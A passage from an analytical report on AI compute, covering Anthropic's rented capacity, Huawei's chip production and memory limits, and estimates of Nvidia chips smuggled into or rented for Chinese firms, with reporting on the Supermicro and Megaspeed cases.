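The total is 2.1 to 2.5 million H100e, about twice the estimate for the end of 2025. Applying the lower prices to the whole bill would give 2.8 to 3.7 million. Both calculations treat the entire bill as rent for chips, although it also covers other infrastructure. The price of Anthropic's older contracts is also uncertain. Still, Anthropic spent almost five times as much in the third quarter as it had a year earlier, and its compute probably grew much less.

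Spending is likely to rise again in the fourth quarter. If Anthropic is SpaceX's largest customer, it was paying about $1.7 billion a month over the summer, well below the $3.1 billion due once SpaceX has delivered everything.

### Renting from competitors

Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Anthropic and also compete with it. The prospectus warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports. Google, for example, could give chips to DeepMind instead of Anthropic.

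These suppliers also have reasons to keep Anthropic well supplied with chips, because they own shares in it, buy its models and depend on its payments. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon equal about 19% of the $578 billion of cloud business that Amazon had under contract but not yet delivered at the end of September. Amazon has also offered Anthropic up to $15 billion in further financing, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity, according to Zinner. Google has offered up to $20 billion on other conditions.

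SpaceX is a less secure supplier because either side can end the contract at short notice. Elon Musk said in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if the contract ended, it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them for its own models. If the estimate at the June price is right, SpaceX could take back more than a million H100e in 2027 on 90 days' notice. Doing so would lose it a lot of money, since its largest customer accounted for 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter.

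Anthropic tries to limit these risks by spreading its work across suppliers. It has built software that assigns tasks to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips in different clouds. It is also starting a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips in dedicated data centres that partners build and run. Anthropic expects this long-term capacity to replace some of its expensive short-term compute. But some of the partners have to borrow to build the data centres and buy the chips, so Anthropic would depend less on its competitors and more on lenders.

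## How many AI chips China can make

Chinese developers use chips designed in China, foreign chips located in China and chips they rent abroad. The Chinese-designed chips are relatively easy to count because several of their makers publish sales figures or are preparing to go public. ChinaTalk estimated that these chips totaled about 904,000 H100e through early 2026, with a 90% range from 560,000 to 1.1 million.

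| Maker | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei (Ascend 910C) | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Huawei (Ascend 910B) | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 71,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 27,000 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 26,000 |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 37,000 |

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute. The total may already be out of date. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts sales of the 910C at 907,000 by the end of March, which would raise the total to about 1.1 million H100e.

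Many of these chips were designed in China but contain foreign-made parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and memory from South Korea. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so the Ascends in ChinaTalk's count needed about 1.9 million dies. TSMC could have made all of those, although Patel and colleagues think that Chinese factories made some. Past sales are therefore a poor guide to how many chips China can make by itself.

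### From wafers to finished chips

Inside China, Huawei gets its dies from SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC prints many dies on each silicon wafer, and some of them have defects. A packaging plant then mounts two working dies beside several stacks of memory. Most AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies piled on top of one another. Huawei's output is then:

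Finished chips = share that survives packaging × the smaller of (working dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so the share that work falls quickly with size. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, the same density of defects would leave 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The same calculation gives about 18% for the 910C's dies (665 square millimetres) and 35% for the dies in this year's Ascend 950 (about 400 square millimetres). The higher share of working dies is probably why Huawei made the new chip smaller, even though it is slower, with an 8-bit speed of about 0.5 H100e compared with nearly 0.8 for the 910C.

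About 140 of the smaller dies fit on a standard wafer. If 50 work and 80% of packages succeed, each wafer gives about 20 finished chips. At that rate, 1.5 million Ascend 950s would take 75,000 wafers a year, or 6,250 a month. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that SMIC would be able to make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, so Huawei would need about a tenth of that capacity. Making 1.5 million 910Cs instead would take more than a third of it. The 70% starting figure is only an example, but yields would have to be far worse for wafer supply to limit production.

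The estimate based on memory supply is much lower. Each Huawei 910C chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million chips if memory were unlimited.

Huawei has partly designed around the shortage by making two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950DT uses HBM and has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The 950PR has only 1.6 TB/s, because it probably uses memory closer to the cheaper kind found in phones. Huawei sells it for prefill, where bandwidth matters less.

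Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production by adding up how many chips each source of memory can support. The last column below shows Epoch's chip counts multiplied by the chips' 8-bit ratings.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 | 339,000 |
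| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei's chips come to 1.5 million, equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make an estimated 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, which is roughly 25 times as much computing power. The gap is this large because Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips and each has roughly a seventh of the computing power.

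The smuggling row is close to a guess, because Epoch AI treats unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory as smuggling and assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte. But removing the row would lower the total by less than 5%.

### Why forecasts range from 240,000 chips to 5 million

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, used a simpler method. McGuire started from public estimates of Huawei's chip production, assumed that production would grow, and then doubled the resulting figures to get an aggressive case. The table compares this with the other forecasts for 2026. The shares for Patel and colleagues use Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia.

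| Forecast for 2026 | Huawei chips | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 0.5% |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | about 1% |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | under 3% |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million | under 4% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | about 4% |
| Patel and colleagues, unlimited memory | over 5 million | about 17% |

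The forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about how much memory Huawei can get. Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, though they are sometimes read as optimists about Chinese production because they thought SMIC could make enough dies for millions of Ascends. They expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI thinks that some of the HBM stockpile lasted into 2026 and that half of Huawei's chips now use slower memory. Those two differences explain most of the gap between the forecasts of 300,000 and 1.5 million chips.

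McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, which he called aggressive and which was twice the highest public estimate he cited. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made about that many, and Patel and colleagues had forecast 805,000 three months before McGuire wrote. His conclusion still holds because Nvidia's output is so large that even 5 million 910Cs would leave Nvidia ahead by almost 6 to 1.

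Looking further ahead, Epoch AI forecasts what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. On this basis Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028. This sounds like rapid catching up, but Nvidia is also raising the amount of computing it gets from each gigabyte of memory:

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 = a gap of nearly 200 times in compute.
- 2028: 11 × 9 = a gap of about 100 times.

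Measured by memory bandwidth, the gap is 32 times rather than 71. These ratios aren't comparable with the 25 times above, which includes foreign HBM and slower memory. Most of the increase from 25 times in 2026 to 100 times in 2028 would come from leaving out Huawei's other sources of memory, not from a collapse in its position.

The 2028 forecast depends on a very steep increase in the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates in which CXMT goes from 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. It then assumes that Huawei gets 65% to 75% of this memory, although Cambricon, Alibaba and others want it too. Recent reporting suggests that the increase may be starting slowly. Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker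 yet had HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a supplier. The 240,000 chips in Epoch AI's model are therefore too many, unless someone is making more memory than outsiders can see.

Huawei admitted at a September event that it cannot meet demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. It also brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, took the faster schedule into account and still expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia through 2030. Huawei now aims for seven times the performance over two generations, where its earlier plan implied four. Part of the gain comes from calculating with fewer bits, so it would not all appear in an 8-bit count.

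The main constraint is that SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on a chip. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking one layer of logic on another, but it doesn't plan to do so in its AI chips until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to do the same in 2028, with denser layers.

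With more memory, Huawei could produce much more computing power, but still far less than Nvidia. If it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would make about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, which is more than ten times its output this year but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

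### Horinger and the electricity argument

China's advantage is its electricity supply. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the US, and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of capacity between 2026 and 2030. Partly for this reason, Elon Musk has predicted that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power. OpenAI warns of an "electron gap", though the warning serves its interest in getting Washington to make new power plants easier to build. Jensen Huang's case for using more, weaker chips also depends on China's electricity supply.

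Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100e of computing power and 170 megawatts of IT power, at a cost of $6.4 billion. Cottier and Bye think only two of the other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed it.

Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Three buildings show signs of operation, such as vapour above a cooling tower and coloured smears where fans were turning, and a fourth should open this month. The images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building was filled with the chips Huawei was selling four months earlier, which gives about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Uncertainty about the chips is one reason their 90% range is so wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. If the estimate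 is right, this one site holds about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by March, which is plausible for a flagship site.

The comparison with SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, separates the effect of power from the effect of chips:

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power (megawatts) | 170 | 946 |
| Compute (H100e) | 81,000 | 1.11 million |
| H100e per megawatt | 476 | 1,173 |

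Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's compute but 18% of its power. Huawei could make up for its chips' lower efficiency with more electricity. Matching Colossus 2 with 910Cs would take about 2.3 gigawatts, or 0.2% of China's average power generation. But it would also take about 1.5 million 910Cs, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March.

China as a whole also seems to have enough electricity for its AI chips. At Horinger's efficiency, all the Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's count would need 1.9 gigawatts. Even at half that efficiency, they would need less than 4. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, compared with 56 in the US. Published estimates of the Chinese figure differ 15-fold, and many older buildings can't cool AI servers. Cottier and Bye left out the northern part of Horinger,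 for example, because it has too few cooling towers. Still, electricity doesn't seem to be what limits Chinese compute today, so more of it probably wouldn't help.

Electricity could matter more by limiting the US. Yew and Wen cite an estimate that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies. If American labs had chips they couldn't yet power, the gap in working compute would grow more slowly than the gap in chip production.

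### What Huawei's chips can do in practice

In July 2026, a transcript leaked of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answering investors' questions. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, tested that ratio of 4 to 1 by modelling how the chips would perform on different work:

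| Measure | Huawei chips needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Arithmetic and inference | 3 to 5 |
| Training frontier models | 8 to 10 |

Liang's ratio is therefore reasonable for answering users (inference) but too generous to Huawei for training. One GB300 has about five times the rated 8-bit speed of an Ascend 950DT, but Cunningham estimates that it delivers only 2.9 to 3.3 times as much inference. Its advantage is larger in training because Huawei's chips lose more time to communication and failures. These estimates are based on published specifications and a few reported results, not side-by-side tests.

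Cunningham's most surprising estimate is that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300. For that to be true, it would have to draw about a third as much power. But Epoch AI projects that the next building at Horinger will add 135 megawatts for about 76,000 950DTs, or nearly 1,800 watts each, which is about 80% of what a GB300 needs. If that is right, the 950DT uses about two and a half times as much energy per token as the GB300. Nobody outside Huawei and its customers can yet say which estimate is more accurate.

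The best evidence for training comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which disclosed that it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Meituan did not name the chip but said it had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. This rules out the 910C and the 950, and points to the 64-gigabyte 910B or something similar.

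The arithmetic works. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, and it trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. A standard approximation is six calculations per active parameter per token:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = 1.0 × 10²⁵ calculations

A 910B performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips achieved 30% of that, as Huawei has reported for a smaller cluster, 50,000 of them would need 23 days to complete the run without interruptions. Cunningham assumes that, because of failures and restarts, the chips did useful work only 40% to 75% of the time, which lengthens the run to between 31 and 58 days.

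Meituan says it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model during training, which would be impressive on a cluster this size. But it has not said how long the run took or how often chips failed. The cluster's 50,000 910Bs come to only about 17,000 H100e, a sixteenth of Colossus 1. LongCat performs well below the leading models.

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips could complete the main training run for a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days (range 33 to 146). The same number of Nvidia GB300s could do it in about five days. Including the earlier experiments, a lab would need 50,000 to 100,000 of the Huawei chips for much of a year to develop one such model. That is between a sixth and a third of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

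Inference on Huawei chips is further along. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on them. The company said the system was already handling large-scale user traffic. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), it runs on 950DTs, typically starts to answer in 277 milliseconds and then produces 137.9 tokens per second. That is about 7 milliseconds per token, about half the strictest limit in Huawei's earlier test of the 910C, though that test used a different model.

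Those speeds are what one user sees, and don't measure how many users a chip can serve at once. DeepSeek also reports 929,600 input tokens per second per chip, but about 97% of that input was text the system had already processed and stored. Each chip newly processed 26,030 tokens per second.

Analysts disagree about whether other companies could do the same. Shan and Patel (2026) tested the 950PR and called Huawei's ecosystem "already mature" in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek's engineers wrote much of the low-level software that makes the chips run its models well, so its success is weak evidence that customers without such a team could succeed too. Publishing the code should help them. But DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to use Nvidia chips for their most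 important training runs, according to Cunningham.

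## Foreign chips in China, bought legally or smuggled

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had legally bought foreign chips equivalent to about 460,000 H100s by early 2026, with a 90% range from 395,000 to 570,000. That is about half the computing power of the Chinese-designed chips in the same count. Smuggled chips may well add more computing power than the legal ones, but analysts have to estimate the amount from criminal cases and press reports.

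### Legal purchases up to 2025

| Chip | When China could buy it | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020–2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 2022–2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 2022–2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024–2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | – | 36,000 | 22,000 |

The H20 accounts for three-quarters of the chips but just under half of the computing power. Memory bandwidth is the better guide for inference, and by that measure the H20s equal 1.8 million H100s.

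These figures are fairly reliable because the sellers are listed companies and Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 imports at almost $18 billion, or 1.5 million chips at about $12,000 each. The A100 is harder to count because Nvidia sold it worldwide, and uncertainty about China's share of those sales causes most of the range.

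### Licences and deliveries of the H200 in 2026

The US approved sales of the much faster H200 to ten Chinese companies in 2026, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. If all ten companies got the full amount, the licences covered a million H100e, more than twice all the earlier legal purchases.

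Far fewer H200s have reached Chinese data centres. In July a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. Even if all ten approved companies had that many, the total would be only about 100,000 H100e.

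The main obstacle has been the Chinese government, which wants companies to rely less on American chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a July report that Beijing might let in fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training only. It also cites two people who said about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

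The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and has since stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the 2024 price of about $28,000 each, that would buy 86,000 H200s, a seventh of the reported stockpile. Perhaps Nvidia recorded most of the others as sales elsewhere, or had not yet sold them, or the two people's figure is too high. If the stockpile is real and Beijing releases it, China's legally bought foreign compute will more than double.

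ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered over $35 billion worth of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules allow. The order, for more than 3 million cards, could also change the count, because ChinaTalk's total includes neither these cards nor the H200s.

### Estimating smuggling from the chips that went missing

In April 2026, Epoch AI made two estimates of how much computing power smugglers had physically moved into China by the end of 2025. One was based on chips leaving legitimate supply, and the other on chips on sale in China.

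For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations. They cover about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. About 90% of that computing power comes from two cases, one involving the server maker Supermicro (141,000 H100 equivalents) and the other Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (111,000). Ten smaller cases add about 30,000.

Some of these chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI discounts them. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers got there, and anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also assumes that the reports are about 80% accurate overall. With the midpoints of those ranges, the calculation is:

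- Supermicro: 141,000 × 75% = 106,000 H100e.
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 50% = 55,000 H100e.
- Smaller cases: 30,000 H100e.
- Total after the discount for accuracy: 191,000 × 80% = 153,000 H100e.

The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators and reporters have found. The answer depends heavily on it:

| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) |
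|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's central assumption is a detection rate of 25%, and its full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100e, somewhat below the simplified result. Its 90% interval runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million, almost the same as the range in the table, so nearly all of the uncertainty in this estimate can come from the detection rate alone. Epoch AI gives the top of its range for that rate as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

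The 25% figure draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where detection rates are about 25% and 33% respectively. Epoch AI expects investigators to detect more chip smuggling than drug smuggling, because catching a regular chip smuggler also reveals earlier shipments. This argument is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about how many chip smugglers get caught.

A detection rate of 25% means that undiscovered smugglers moved about 460,000 H100e, the equivalent of more than three schemes as large as the entire alleged Supermicro scheme. That may be too many to have gone unnoticed, since large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones. But the Supermicro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and prosecutors announced charges only in March 2026, so other large schemes could still be unknown.

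### Estimating smuggling from the sellers in China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them and reporters can count the dealers. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Epoch AI's second estimate starts from these counts:

Chips smuggled = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that pass through sellers

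Epoch AI takes most of its method from an earlier estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at CNAS. For 2024, it assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers each handled roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers and that companies arrange the rest themselves. With 75 sellers handling 1,600 chips each, which are roughly the geometric means of those ranges, sellers would account for 120,000 chips. Dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000 smuggled chips.

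Sales volume is the most uncertain input, because its upper limit is almost 60 times its lower limit. Many sellers told reporters that they handled dozens of chips a month, while others described single orders of 200, 300 or 2,000. One company, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months of 2025, when the US had blocked exports of the H20. A few sellers of that size would add more to the total than all the small ones combined.

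This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then blends the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on missing chips. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The blend is closer to the estimate with less weight because both estimates have a long upper tail. Epoch AI averages random draws from each, and the occasional very large draw raises the typical average above what the two medians would suggest.

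Averaging also narrows the interval, because errors in the two estimates often offset each other. The low end of the combined interval is therefore higher than that of either original. But the two estimates use some of the same press investigations, so both could be wrong in the same direction, and the true uncertainty is probably wider than the combined interval.

If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smugglers brought more computing power into China than Chinese companies bought legally, even though they brought in only about 466,000 chips, compared with nearly 2 million legal ones. Most of the legal chips are slow H20s, while smugglers have a strong incentive to choose the fastest chips.

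### How the three estimates differ

The table compares the median estimates in H100e.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's yearly figures don't add up exactly to its total because they are medians of separate distributions.

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI interprets about a third of these as older A100s, which puts the total at only 103,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk counted all 140,000 as H100s or H200s, so its figure is higher. Epoch AI's own estimate is 169,000 chips, with a smaller share of A100s.

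Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates for 2025 differ mainly in the number of Blackwells. Epoch AI assumes that Blackwells made up about half of the smuggled chips, because the *Financial Times* reported that the B200 was the most sought-after model and widely available, and the Supermicro indictment describes shipments of B200s. The average smuggled chip therefore counts as about 1.7 H100e in Epoch AI's estimate and 1.4 in ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI also counts about 30% more chips that year.

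All three medians are well within the others' ranges, but their agreement is weak confirmation because the estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk built directly on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers from the same CNAS work. The estimates are also highly sensitive to new cases. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e in response to the Supermicro indictment.

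### What the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases establish

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. They included Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant.

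Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't show how many chips reached China. Prosecutors allege that $510 million of servers got there in April and May 2025, about a fifth of the $2.5 billion. They also say that brokers diverted most of the servers the front company ordered, which is why Epoch AI assumes that at least half reached China. Liaw's trial could narrow the range. Ron Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that it has moved to March 2027.

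The case also shows how inspections can miss smuggled chips. According to prosecutors, Sun helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 for a US official to inspect, after the real ones had already gone to China. Surveillance footage allegedly shows him and another man using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number labels, which they then stuck on the dummies.

The evidence against Megaspeed is less developed. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 are the ones in Epoch AI's table. They might be in China, or in data centres elsewhere that Nvidia did not see. If they are elsewhere, they could still serve Chinese customers, but they would count as rented abroad rather than smuggled.

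The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for understating her role in the company, and they are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

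Malaysia is checking whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary, SpeedMatrix, sent chips on to other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that the US has since put SpeedMatrix on a trade blacklist and that DayOne, a large data-centre company, has cut ties with it.

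At a detection rate of 25%, the simplified estimate falls from 612,000 to 434,000 H100e if none of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, and rises to 790,000 if all of them did. Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Prosecutors have also charged a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips if each had eight.

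### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

For years Nvidia said that smugglers were not getting its most advanced chips into China. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged the smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls.

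Huang said he learned of the US investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. These events make the gap of 50,000 chips more suspicious, but don't show where the chips went.

The admission is more credible because it was against Huang's interests. However, reports of the testimony include no estimate of how many chips smugglers moved, so it is better evidence that large-scale smuggling occurred than of any particular total.

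### How useful smuggled chips are in large clusters

There is now more direct evidence that smuggled chips end up in data centres. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies installed Nvidia Blackwell chips at a Shanghai site linked to Huang. The server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped to Malaysia a server with banned Nvidia chips that was later found in Shanghai, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

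Neither report shows that a Chinese lab has trained a large model on smuggled chips. ChinaTalk questions how usable smuggled chips are in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. Repairs matter most in large training runs, where one failed chip can hold up the rest.

Buyers may also struggle to assemble enough matching chips. Someone who buys 200 or 300 at a time would need dozens of purchases to build a cluster of 10,000. The size of the Supermicro case doesn't show whether buyers can get around this problem, since prosecutors say the servers went through a network of brokers, who could have sold them in small lots.

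Inference and small experiments don't need large clusters. A server with eight H200s has more than 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with several hundred billion parameters at 8 bits each. Smuggled chips are therefore probably worth close to their full H100e count for this work, as long as they keep running, and less for the largest training runs. Nobody has published measurements of how much work smuggled chips do.

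High asking prices suggest that buyers find these chips useful. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person cited by AsiaOne. Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan. The rise in H200 prices suggests that supply fell behind demand in 2026, either because smugglers delivered fewer chips or because Chinese companies wanted many more.

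## How much compute Chinese firms rent abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent, in other countries, Nvidia chips they were not allowed to import. ChinaTalk estimates that they rented about 1 million H100e abroad in early 2026, more than they had from Chinese-designed chips, legal imports or smuggling. The rental figure is the least certain part of ChinaTalk's count. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for large rentals, though the deadline for existing rentals is 17 February 2027.

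### How ByteDance uses chips it cannot buy

Even before the new rule, exporters needed a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company in any country, as BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains. ByteDance therefore could not buy Blackwells for its own data centre in Malaysia unless the exporter had a licence. But a cloud company headquartered elsewhere could buy the chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to ByteDance, whose engineers could use them from China.

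This was lawful because of how the US defined an export. In January 2009 BIS concluded that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The AI Diffusion rule, which the Trump administration withdrew, would have made overseas leasing of restricted chips to Chinese customers a violation, TechSpot reports.

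ByteDance's cluster with the American provider Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, is the biggest variable in ChinaTalk's estimate. ChinaTalk also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that ByteDance worked with Nvidia through a smaller provider, Aolani Cloud.

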